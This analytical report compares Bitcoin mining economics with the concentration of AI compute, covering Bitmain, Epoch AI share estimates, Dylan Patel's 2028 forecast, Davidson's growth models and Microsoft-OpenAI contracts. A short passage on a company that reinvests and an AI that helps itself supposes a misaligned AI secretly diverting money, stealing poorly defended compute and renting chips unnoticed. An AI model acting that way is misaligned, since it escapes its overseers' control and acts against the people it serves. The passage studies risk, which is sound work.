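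Manufacturers needed money to produce these chips before they had anything to sell, and few investors took Bitcoin seriously, so many manufacturers asked customers to pay in advance. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early users organised and financed a new chip industry. Miners' past income was therefore not the only source of money in this race either.

Some customers waited many months for their mining machines. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, began taking orders in June 2012 and was shipping by May 2013, after eight months of delays, according to SiliconANGLE's *Butterfly Labs’ Bitcoin Kerfuffle is “Classic” Startup Mistake* (2013). Its next model was also late, and by March 2014 some buyers had been waiting for more than six months. The Swedish company KnCMiner delivered its first machines in autumn 2013, but its next generation came late in 2014.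 It later concentrated on mining in its own data centres and went bankrupt in 2016.

A mining machine delivered late earned much less because rivals' machines had arrived in the meantime. IEEE Spectrum's *The Bitcoin Arms Race Is On* predicted that the first ASICs would raise the network's computing power to as much as 50 times its level a year earlier. In early 2013 the network paid out 3,600 new coins a day. A machine with 0.1% of the network's power would have earned 3.6 coins a day, but only about 0.07 once the network grew 50-fold. The rising price of Bitcoin offset some of the loss in dollars, but the buyer could not recover the coins that other miners had earned during the wait.

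### Why Bitmain sold its machines

The Beijing company Bitmain, founded in 2013, came to dominate the market for mining machines. Its share of the market's sales revenue was 74.5% in 2017, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*, which draws on Bitmain's 2018 prospectus for a planned Hong Kong listing. CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018) reports that Bitmain's revenue rose from $137 million in 2015 to $2.5 billion in 2017, and reached $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018.

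Bitmain mined coins too, but its sales of mining machines grew much faster. Hardware sales rose from 79% of its revenue in 2015 to 94% in the first half of 2018. Revenue from its own mining rose from $53 million in 2016 to $199 million in 2017, but its share of the world's mining revenue fell from 9.6% to 6.2%.

If $199 million was 6.2% of the total, miners worldwide earned about $3.2 billion in 2017. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO* (2018), an analysis of leaked company documents, puts Bitmain's equipment sales that year at $2.3 billion with a gross margin of 59%, which gives a gross profit of about $1.4 billion. Some of the machines were for other digital currencies. To earn that much by mining, Bitmain would have needed 43% of the world's mining revenue, even if its machines and electricity had cost nothing.

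Keeping the machines would also have required a lot of electricity. Bitmain sold about 1.07 million of its main model, the Antminer S9, in 2017. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, they needed 1.5 gigawatts together. According to *Incentives Don't Solve Blockchain's Problems* (2019), all Bitcoin mining used 2.55 gigawatts in 2018. Because Bitmain sold the machines, its customers had to find the power and buildings for them.

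Customers also took on much of the risk. The average price of an S9 dropped from $1,719 in the first quarter of 2018 to $499 by late August, after the price of Bitcoin fell, and customers who had just bought at the higher price bore that loss. Bitmain still bore the risk on machines it had not yet sold. It had ordered too many because it expected the boom of late 2017 to continue, which left it with a surplus of about $1 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Crypto giant Bitmain reveals all in prospectus for Hong Kong IPO*. It had also prepaid $866 million to TSMC, which made its chips. BitMEX Research estimated that Bitmain lost 11.6% on each S9 at the August price, assuming production costs hadn't fallen. Bitmain's application to list in Hong Kong lapsed in March 2019.

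Arnosti and Weinberg offer a more general explanation, which would apply even if Bitmain had plenty of cheap power. Suppose the best manufacturer can build a machine for $500 and the next best can build an equally powerful one for $700. If the best manufacturer refuses to sell, other miners buy the $700 machine. If it sells at $699, their costs barely change and it earns $199 on each machine. Refusing to sell would lose it that profit and hardly weaken its rivals.

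Arnosti and Weinberg found an exception in an example with three miners, where the best manufacturer earns 44.4% of the total reward if it keeps its hardware but only 43.8% if it sells. Selling lets in a third miner who could not otherwise compete, and the revenue from sales doesn't fully make up for the coins the manufacturer loses. They show that refusing to sell can be stable only under strict conditions. One is that every active miner can make hardware at least as cheaply as every miner that stays out.

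Bitmain's chip business was closer to the AI loop than mining itself was, because Bitmain could spend income from chips on developing better ones. But its large income didn't keep it ahead. BitMEX Research reports that Bitmain failed three times to develop a more efficient Bitcoin chip, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. By August 2018, rivals were selling machines that used 65 to 80 watts for the same computing power that took 110 watts on Bitmain's S9. A former Bitmain design director had reportedly founded one of the rivals.

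### Pools and ownership

Much of the worry about one miner controlling Bitcoin came from the size of mining pools. A small miner working alone might wait years to find a solution, so it joins a pool whose members combine their guesses and share the coins. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.io briefly had about half of all mining power. This was alarming because anyone who controls a majority can spend the same coins twice. Many members moved to other pools, and GHash.io promised to stay below 40%.

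However, pool members owned their machines and could leave within minutes, so a pool's size is weak evidence of who bought the hardware. In the six months to late August 2018, Bitmain's two pools and a third in which it had invested handled about 48% of Bitcoin mining. Bitmain's own machines had earned only 6.2% of mining revenue the year before. Ownership was also concentrated, but less so. Arnosti and Weinberg cite an estimate that 11 large organisations together controlled more than half of the world's mining power.

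A similar distinction matters for AI compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world's supply at the end of 2025 but rented out much of it. But a cloud customer can't leave as easily as a member of a mining pool, because it may have signed a multi-year lease and might find no other chips to rent.

### Entry until the profit is gone

Economists often assume that anyone can start mining and that newcomers keep arriving until expected profit falls to zero. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) describes the equilibrium model of Prat and Walter (2021), in which free entry caps mining revenue and makes the network's computing power predictable.

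Suppose a machine costs $4 a day, with $2 for electricity and $2 for its purchase, including a normal return on the money. If the network pays out $10 million a day and two million machines are running, each earns $5. Newcomers then add machines until 2.5 million are running and each earns $4. If the price of Bitcoin doubles, they add more until five million are running.

The number of machines responds more slowly to a price fall because owners can't undo their purchases. If the payout drops from $10 million to $5 million, the 2.5 million machines earn $2 each. That covers the electricity, so their owners keep them running even though they will never recover what they paid. The number of machines therefore falls less when mining pays badly than it rises when mining pays well. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) reports that Prat and Walter found such fixed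 costs to be a significant part of the total cost of mining.

Better machines don't change this outcome for long. In *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020), free entry makes the network's total computing power grow only as fast as hardware improves. A miner therefore has to keep reinvesting at the usual pace just to keep its share of the network.

### How a small cost advantage becomes a large share

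Prat and Walter assume that all miners can buy the same hardware at the same price. Arnosti and Weinberg let costs differ, and conclude that a few cheap miners will hold much of the network. Their result follows from what one more unit of mining power earns:

income from one more unit = market reward per unit × (1 − the miner's share)

The market reward per unit is the total payout divided by the total power. A large miner gets less than this from an extra unit because the added power also reduces what its existing machines earn. It expands until one more unit earns only what it costs, so:

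share = 1 − the miner's cost per unit / market reward per unit

For example, a network might pay $100 a day for 100 units of computing power, or $1 per unit. Many small miners, which economists call a competitive fringe, have costs of $1 per unit and just break even. A miner with costs of 80 cents, 20% lower than theirs, will run 20 units and hold 20% of the network. A 21st unit would raise its income from $20 to $20.79, a gain of 79 cents, but would cost 80 cents to run.

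| Cost below the market reward | Share of mining power | Profit as a share of all mining revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% |

A miner's profit grows with the square of its share of the network, because a miner with lower costs both runs more machines and earns more on each. In October 2020 miners were earning about 93 cents for every billion billion guesses. By this formula, a miner with costs of 88 cents for the same number of guesses would hold 5.4% of the network, and one with costs of 83 cents would hold 10.8% and make four times as much profit.

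The formula also shows when a newcomer should stay out. In an earlier version of the paper, Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) show that a newcomer can't make a profit if the percentages by which each cheaper miner's costs are below its own add up to 100 or more. Three miners with costs 20% lower and five with costs 10% lower are enough, because the total is 110.

The 20% share assumes that the cheap miner expects the others' computing power to stay fixed. If the small miners instead shut down one machine for each one it added, the reward would stay at $1 per unit, and the cheap miner would gain 20 cents on every extra unit until it had the whole network. In practice, small miners tend to keep running machines they have already paid for, at least until the machines wear out. The cheap miner's share could therefore rise well above 20% over several years if it had enough electricity and buildings.

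Bitmain's record suggests that these practical limits matter a great deal. In 2017, an S9 mining machine cost Bitmain about $557 to make and customers about $1,257 to buy. Arnosti and Weinberg estimate that a year's electricity cost roughly as much as the machine. If everyone pays $1,257 for electricity, Bitmain's total cost is about 28% lower than its customers', and the formula predicts that it will have 28% of the network. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) also uses Bitmain as an example of a miner that could become dominant through its advantages. But Bitmain's actual share of mining revenue was 6.2%.

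One likely reason is that Bitmain could get only a limited number of chips. Whenever this limited production, each machine it kept was one it couldn't sell for $1,257, so its hardware effectively cost it as much as it cost its customers, and it lost its 28% advantage.

### Chip research as an arms race

Miners can also lower their costs by developing better chips. In an early version of the paper by Capponi and colleagues, Alsabah and Capponi treated this development as an arms race that could concentrate mining. The cost-share formula shows why each miner would join the race, even though they all end up worse off.

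Suppose four miners have equal costs and compete for $100 a day. Each has 25% of the computing power and makes a daily profit of $6.25. If one of them develops a chip that halves its costs, its share rises to 57% and its profit to about $33, while the others make about $2 each. Once the others develop equally good chips, all four are back at 25% and $6.25. The network's computing power has doubled, but each miner has paid for research. None of them could safely have skipped it, because a miner left as the only one without the new chip could no longer have mined at a profit.

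The 2021 version by Capponi and colleagues reaches a more hopeful conclusion about small miners. In this model, separate manufacturers develop the chips and any miner can buy them. A miner also has a limited supply of cheap electricity, so each additional machine costs more to run. When the payout rises, the largest miners can't expand enough to take it all, and smaller ones can enter.

New hardware also helps a miner with old machines more than one that already has good ones. If the latest machine produces a unit for 50 cents and two miners each replace half of their fleets, a miner with costs of 90 cents a unit gets down to 70, a saving of 22%, while one with costs of 60 cents gets down to 55, a saving of 8%. This example leaves out the cost of upgrading, which is usually higher for small miners because they find it harder to raise money and get new machines on time.

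Capponi and colleagues find some support for their model in Bitcoin's history, where the network's computing power has risen less than proportionally with the mining reward. Limits on miners' capacity would explain this, but so could slow deliveries of machines. Their model differs from Arnosti and Weinberg's mainly in how quickly a low-cost miner runs out of places to expand.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

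It is harder for one Bitcoin miner to pull ahead than for one AI lab. Miners share a fixed number of coins, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could both increase their revenue at the same time. A higher Bitcoin price makes those coins worth more, but a miner can't raise the price by buying machines. An AI lab, however, can use extra compute to do work that nobody was paying for before.

Bitcoins are also identical, so nobody pays extra for one from the best miner. Customers pay more for a better AI model, and compute helps make the model better. A lab that doubles its compute might therefore more than double its income, which a miner can't do by doubling its computing power.

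Arnosti and Weinberg's 2018 version represents advantages of size by raising each miner's power to an exponent α. Every miner that stays in the market must then have a share of at least 1 − 1/α. If α is 1.1, doubling a miner's power multiplies its claim on the reward by 2.14, and at most 11 miners can stay in the market. If α is 1.5, at most three can. Under such conditions, an established miner can even keep out a newcomer with lower costs.

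Nobody has measured this exponent for AI labs. Suppose that doubling the compute used to serve customers doubles income at the same quality, and that a 1% increase in training compute raises revenue by another 0.28%, as the values in the earlier growth test imply (0.7 × 0.4). The exponent would then be about 1.28, and the market would have room for at most four labs. This calculation isn't a forecast, because it relies on assumed values and a fixed market, but it shows that even a modest advantage of size could reduce the number of competitors.

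Guessing numbers to mine Bitcoin also does nothing to improve the miner's technology, whereas an AI lab's compute helps to develop its next model. The weak compounding in mining is therefore poor evidence that the compute feedback loop is weak for AI labs.

Miners' experience with late deliveries does apply to AI labs. In the earlier delay formula, late chips slow a lab's growth because it can't reinvest income it hasn't earned. In mining, the income itself also shrinks when rivals' machines arrive first. A growing market partly protects AI labs from this. But a lab that ordered chips expecting to be ahead of its rivals might have to charge less for the same work if they caught up before the chips were running.

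The lesson about sellers from Bitcoin mining is at least as strong for AI. A chipmaker often earns more by supplying all the competitors than by competing with them, and keeping its best chips for itself achieves little if rivals can buy almost equally good ones elsewhere. This helps explain why Google supplies its TPUs to Anthropic, which could otherwise buy more from Nvidia or Amazon. The argument is weaker during a shortage, when a rival may have no other supplier. But a shortage also raises the price a chip can sell for, so keeping it makes sense only if the owner has a very profitable use for it.

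Entering frontier AI is harder than entering Bitcoin mining was. A newcomer to mining needed money, electricity and machines that anyone could buy. A newcomer to frontier AI also needs researchers and a model good enough to attract customers, so profits can last longer before new companies compete them away. But several well-funded labs already have good models and can respond to high profits by ordering more compute, just as miners did.

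Under the cost-share formula, a technical lead can raise a company's income without giving it an equally large share of the world's chips. Suppose AI were a fixed market in which one lab got 25% more paid work from each chip than a fringe of equally matched rivals. Its cost per unit of work would be 20% lower than theirs, so it would take 20% of the revenue. It would need only about 17% of the compute, because each of its chips would do more work.

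### From mining sites to AI data centres

Many Bitcoin miners now supply the AI industry. In April 2024 the number of new coins per solution halved to 3.125, as it does about every four years, which immediately reduced miners' income in coins. Meanwhile, AI companies were willing to pay for land with a large connection to the electricity grid, which the miners already had.

Some companies had moved from mining to AI earlier. CoreWeave mined the digital currency Ethereum before it became an AI cloud company, and Crusoe mined Bitcoin with gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. Core Scientific, a large American miner that had been through bankruptcy, agreed in 2024 to host CoreWeave's chips for 12 years.

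The deals became much larger in 2025. In November the miner IREN announced a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing from its site at Childress, Texas. On the same day, Cipher Mining announced a 15-year lease to Amazon worth about $5.5 billion, under which it planned to deliver 300 megawatts in 2026. Later that month Bitfarms said it would wind down its Bitcoin mining over the next two years and use its sites for AI.

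These contracts cover different things. Cipher's is worth about $1.2 million a year per megawatt, for a building with power and cooling where Amazon installs its own chips. IREN's is worth nearly $10 million a year per megawatt, based on the 200 megawatts of computing equipment IREN planned for the contract. But IREN has to provide the chips, and it agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and related equipment from Dell. Its price is close to the $10 million to $15 million that Dylan Patel gave as the usual annual cost of a megawatt of AI compute.

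A miner that switches to AI chips usually has to rebuild its site or put up new buildings. Mining machines can run in simple sheds with fans and stop whenever electricity becomes expensive, but AI customers need liquid cooling, fast networks and power that doesn't fail. The main benefit of reusing a mining site is avoiding the long wait for a grid connection.

Former mining sites could help a leading lab expand, but its rivals and young companies with a strong backer can use them too. In August 2025, for example, Google agreed to cover part of the rent that Fluidstack had promised to the miner TeraWulf, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return.

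Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment gives some miners a reason to keep mining rather than give up their sites to AI companies. If machines with a fifth of the network's computing power shut down, mining becomes easier and each remaining machine earns 25% more coins. AI companies then have to offer more for the next site.

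## Forecasts that one or two companies will hold most of the world's compute

Bitcoin mining never came under one owner, even though the miners with the lowest costs could keep buying machines. Since long before ChatGPT, writers on AI have debated whether an AI project could instead reinvest its gains until it overtook everyone else. Recent forecasts are about OpenAI and Anthropic specifically, and the boldest is that the two will control most of the world's compute by the end of 2028.

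### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how quickly an AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary firm that spends millions on tools that help improve one another. It keeps its best tools to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

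Hanson thought this unlikely and pointed to a real attempt. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team built the first computer mouse and early versions of hypertext and video conferencing, partly to speed up its own work. The team had a head start on the most powerful technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small improvements before they become really productive, and these usually come from a large community of makers and users.

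Hanson also listed conditions that keep the winner of such a race close to the others. One applies directly to chips. When firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers, who can normally sell to its rivals as well. Other conditions are leaks of information, antitrust action and firms owning shares in each other, as Google and Amazon now own shares in Anthropic. His *Dreams of Autarky* argues more generally that people who write about future technology forget how much everyone depends on trade with specialists.

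Yudkowsky's answer was that self-improvement compounds. *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, compares holding a fixed amount of bonds with using the interest to buy more. If $100 of bonds pays 10% a year, an owner who sets the interest aside has $300 after 20 years, and one who reinvests it has about $673. An AI that rewrites its own software could likewise use each improvement to find the next. Yudkowsky expected this process either to die out or to accelerate rapidly, with little chance of a steady pace in between. One reader objected that compound growth can happen at any rate, so compounding alone doesn't show that self-improvement will be fast.

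*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives hardware a larger role. In one scenario, an AI quickly becomes more capable by "buying (or stealing) access to orders of magnitude more hardware", without waiting for anyone to build chip factories. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show why this delay matters. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, but about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, so the reaction took two minutes to double. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

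An AI project resembles the fast reaction if it can buy existing chips and the slow one if it has to wait for new factories. Few existing chips were for sale during the shortage of spring 2026.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the first project to improve very rapidly could gain such a lead that later projects wouldn't matter. In the short run, the project could get about twice the computers by spending twice the money. If AI came to use much of the world's computing capacity, investors would bid up the price of computing until it matched what another copy of the AI could earn. But if only one project had the technology, it might pay less, because nobody else could earn as much from the machines.

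Hanson replied that a project needs revenue to grow, and that it gives up revenue if it keeps its improvements to itself but lets others build on them if it sells them. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes a similar argument with a model in which AI projects divide their effort between self-improvement and trade. If projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. The leader can have a large advantage for a time if projects keep their progress secret. The labs of 2026 fall between these cases, since they sell access to their models but keep most of their methods secret.

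### A company that reinvests and an AI that helps itself

UberTool is a company with a business plan, while the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario acts for itself. To carry out such a plan, a company has to sign contracts, publish accounts if it is listed, and persuade suppliers and lenders to deal with it. A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might earn or divert money for ends nobody approved. Yudkowsky points out that such an AI might also find it worthwhile to steal poorly defended computing resources. It could then defend them against other AIs.

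A misaligned AI would struggle to buy a large share of the world's compute unnoticed. If it secretly earned $1 billion a year, it could rent about 49,000 H100s at the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour, or roughly 0.3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. But it might not need a large share to do harm, and one running inside a leading lab would already be close to far more compute than it could rent. A company's lawful purchases could therefore increase the compute that a misaligned AI might misuse.

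The companies in today's forecasts also start from a much stronger position than the projects in the old debate. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". OpenAI and Anthropic already use a noticeable share of the world's AI chips.

### The labs' shares at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the two companies together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The table compares Epoch's September figures for five labs with the two estimates of the world total, which are 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two.

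| Lab | Median estimate, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range, millions | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | 11% | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.1 | | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI concluded in May that the five companies probably had less than half of the total. That is right if chips start running quickly, but if they take two quarters to start, the September medians come to almost exactly half.

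Some of the chips are hard to assign to a single company. For instance, when Amazon runs Claude for its own cloud customers, Anthropic gets revenue from those chips but may be unable to move them to research. Epoch AI says the way it counts such arrangements may change its estimates by around 10% to 25%.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore come to use most of the world's chips while owning few of them. The owners could still charge them more or take the chips back as leases ended.

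### Four times a year against three

In Epoch AI's naïve illustration, where two labs quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share starts at 20% and grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The last column of the table shows how much of each year's new compute the labs would have to take, ignoring chips that wear out.

| Year | Share of all compute at year's end | Share of the compute added that year |
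|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

A lab that quadruples its compute in a year adds three chips for every one it already has, while the world adds only two for every one it has. The labs' share of the new compute is therefore one and a half times their share of all compute at the start of the year. In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new chips, which is impossible.

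The timing depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates. If the labs' computing power grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, doubling their share would take 4.5 years instead of 2.4. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold before. With chips that do about 30% more work per watt each year, its computing power would grow roughly 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's.

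Once the labs use nearly all the supply, they can keep increasing their computing power fourfold a year only if chip production speeds up to match. Epoch AI says this would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even though chips get cheaper. If each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of today's world economy. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

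The labs could keep growing during a slowdown. Suppose a lab uses all the world's compute after a year in which the total tripled, and spending on chips then stays flat. Because chips keep improving by 30% a year, its compute would still grow 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.6-fold in the year after and 1.5-fold in the third.

### Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028

Dylan Patel predicted faster concentration on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028 if current trends continue. The last row of the table gives his case for the two labs reaching a combined 100 gigawatts, which he calls "a very aggressive goal".

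| Year | New capacity worldwide | The two labs' share of it | The two labs' new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | about 30% | 9 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 40–50% | 20–25 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 70–80% | 49–56 GW |

The first two years of Patel's case closely match Epoch AI's illustration, in which the labs take 30% and then 40% of new compute. In 2028, however, the labs would take 53% in the illustration and 70% to 80% in Patel's case.

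The labs started 2026 with just under 4 gigawatts, so these additions would bring them to between 82 and 94, less than half of the world's total of a little over 200. Patel reaches a majority by counting computing power instead of electricity, since the labs would hold a large part of the newest and most efficient chips. If each year's chips did 1.5 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, the labs would have about 55% of the world's computing power. If they took only half of the new capacity in 2028, they would have about 42%.

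Patel bases his figure for 2027 on contracts the labs have already signed, but for 2028 he relies on their ability to outbid everyone else. Almost any company can rent Nvidia chips at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, download an open-weight model and earn more than that by selling access to it. The labs would have to outbid these companies, and Patel thinks that taking 70% of the new capacity could require paying $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

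At the lower price, the capacity added in 2028 alone would cost about $1.3 trillion a year, ten times the two labs' combined annualized revenue at the end of October 2026. To cover that themselves, the labs would have to grow their revenue almost threefold each year until the end of 2028 and spend all of it on that year's additions, leaving nothing to pay for older chips. Investors could supply part of the money, but the forecast already looked optimistic by December, because OpenAI's revenue had stalled and chip rents had started to fall. Lower rents make new capacity cheaper, but they also suggest that buyers were competing less fiercely than Patel had expected.

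Patel has doubts too, because of the restrictions on releasing the best models and because Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much of their capacity. He thinks only Meta and SpaceX could plausibly take third place, because they can build data centres before finding a customer and decide later whether to use them or rent them out.

Holding most of the compute might not keep others out of frontier AI. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance's, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, yet their public models are not far behind. Anthropic's main training run for Mythos, one of its strongest models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A rival with much less compute than Anthropic could train a strong model, especially if it copied methods that others had tested. Patel expects the difference in compute to matter more as AI takes over research.

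### What *AI 2027* assumed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research. In the accompanying compute forecast, the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and the leading company holds 15% to 20% of it.

The scenario gives OpenBrain 2 gigawatts and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. OpenAI ended that year with nearly the same power, 1.9 gigawatts, but only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's supply has grown faster than the forecast, roughly tripling in 2025. If it kept tripling each year from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would reach 180 million by the end of 2027.

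The assumption about the leader's share still looks reasonable. If OpenAI's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and the world's grows threefold, OpenAI's share will rise from between 11% and 14% to between 13% and 17% by the end of 2027. OpenBrain's advantage in the story comes mainly from using AI to speed up its own research. A company could therefore gain the kind of power that people fear from concentrated compute while using no more than a fifth of the world's chips.

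### Growth that speeds up with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a more extreme outcome, in which a country that leads in AI comes to produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing, without attacking anyone. He presents the argument as speculative.

When countries grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of the world economy stay the same. An economy that is eight times as large as another will still be eight times as large a century later. This changes if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, which Davidson thinks could happen once AI can do all human work and money can buy more labour. He uses this equation:

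Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the initial output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger has 67% of the total and at first grows at 20% a year, while the smaller grows at 10%. The larger has 73% after two years, 86% after four, and 99% shortly before the end of the fifth. At the end of the fifth year the equation gives it infinite output, so the equation must stop applying before then. Two economies of equal size would stay level, but even a small difference between them would keep growing.

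A similar process could in theory widen the gap between two AI labs if the result of the three-term test for self-sustaining acceleration were above one. But the equation assumes that each economy grows only from its own output, and most of Davidson's objections concern that assumption.

A country that makes up less than half the world economy can't outgrow the rest if the others trade among themselves. The United States, with about 25%, would fall behind a bloc with the other 75%. Davidson thinks the US lead in AI could raise its share above half, just as Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading suddenly, it might have to reinvent the machines that print chips, so Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible.

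An AI lab depends on trade far more than any country does. It needs chips, electricity and buildings from other companies, which can demand a share of its gains. Suppose compute costs $1 per unit and a lab has $4 to spend for each unit it currently uses, so it could quadruple its compute. If suppliers raised the price to $2.50, taking half of the $3 gain, the lab could afford only 1.6 times its current compute. The suppliers could spend their extra income on new chip factories, which could also supply other labs.

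As in the market for chips, competition between the labs helps their suppliers. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems direct workers in German factories. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several competed, most might go to the factories' German owners.

Taxes could also slow the loop. An ordinary tax on profits would have little effect on a company that spends all its revenue on rented compute, because rent is a deductible expense and there would be no profit left to tax. A tax on revenue or data centres would reduce what the company could reinvest, but if it applied equally to every lab, all of them would grow more slowly and the leader's share might not change. Governments may have a strong reason to introduce such taxes, because replacing paid workers with AI would shrink receipts from payroll and income taxes, which Dwarkesh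 Patel puts at more than 80% of American federal revenue.

Davidson takes the spread of technology to competitors most seriously. They can copy the leader's discoveries. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built on training techniques from American companies to make its R1 model. Customers can train their own models on the answers of an AI they pay to use, and anyone who gets hold of a chip or a robot can take it apart. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

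### Davidson's case for a single company

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain by being the first to automate its research. It might then secure its lead by buying most of the world's compute, since its better demonstrations would attract more investors and its better algorithms would get more work from each chip. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals.

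The company would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. To produce more than half of the world's output, it would also need physical capital such as factories and machines. Davidson values the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. Spending even $1 trillion a year would not buy enough, so the company would have to build machines that make more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of these machines and the stock doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

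Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years to get past $400 trillion. Its monopoly would have to last that long, and the rest of the world would have to stop growing. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already gone through a period of rapid software progress. Even so, he thinks it unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, because it would have to hold a strong monopoly and build machines very quickly, and governments would have to not intervene.

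He expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, since a company can more easily coordinate its staff and refuse sales that help competitors. This seems too optimistic while the company depends on customers, because it can't withdraw its model from everyone who might copy it without losing the revenue that pays for its chips. It could keep its best models to itself only if investors replaced that revenue or the models earned money some other way.

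In Davidson's scenario, a company first buys most of the world's compute and then outgrows the world economy. The first stage would take far less money than the second, so a company could reach it without ever coming close to the second. A trillion dollars is roughly what the world spent on AI infrastructure in 2026, but only 0.25% of the world's physical capital.

A company that held most of the world's compute might be able to keep that position after losing its technical lead. Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system before others caught up. A lab could take the more modest step of signing long contracts for future chips and data centres while its revenue is high. Some of Anthropic's contracts already run to 2045, but they protect its position only if it can keep paying.

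## Contracts that limit how AI companies spend their income

A long contract can keep chips from a rival, but it also commits part of a lab's income years in advance. Some contracts also give a supplier a share of the lab's sales or a say in where it buys compute. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has included all of these terms at one time or another, and the two companies rewrote it three times between January 2025 and April 2026.

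### What Microsoft's terms cost OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when it put in $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI therefore couldn't use competing offers to negotiate price or delivery dates. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then buy new capacity from another company only if Microsoft had declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

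The table lists the main terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

| Term | In force | Did it take income? | Did it restrict where OpenAI bought compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive cloud supply | 2019 to January 2025 | Not directly | Yes, to Microsoft |
| Right of first refusal | January to October 2025 | No | Yes, unless Microsoft declined |
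| 20% revenue share | Until 2030, capped since April 2026 | Yes | No |
| AGI clause | Until April 2026 | No, it could have ended the revenue share | No |
| Capped returns for investors | 2019 to October 2025 | Only from profits paid out | No |
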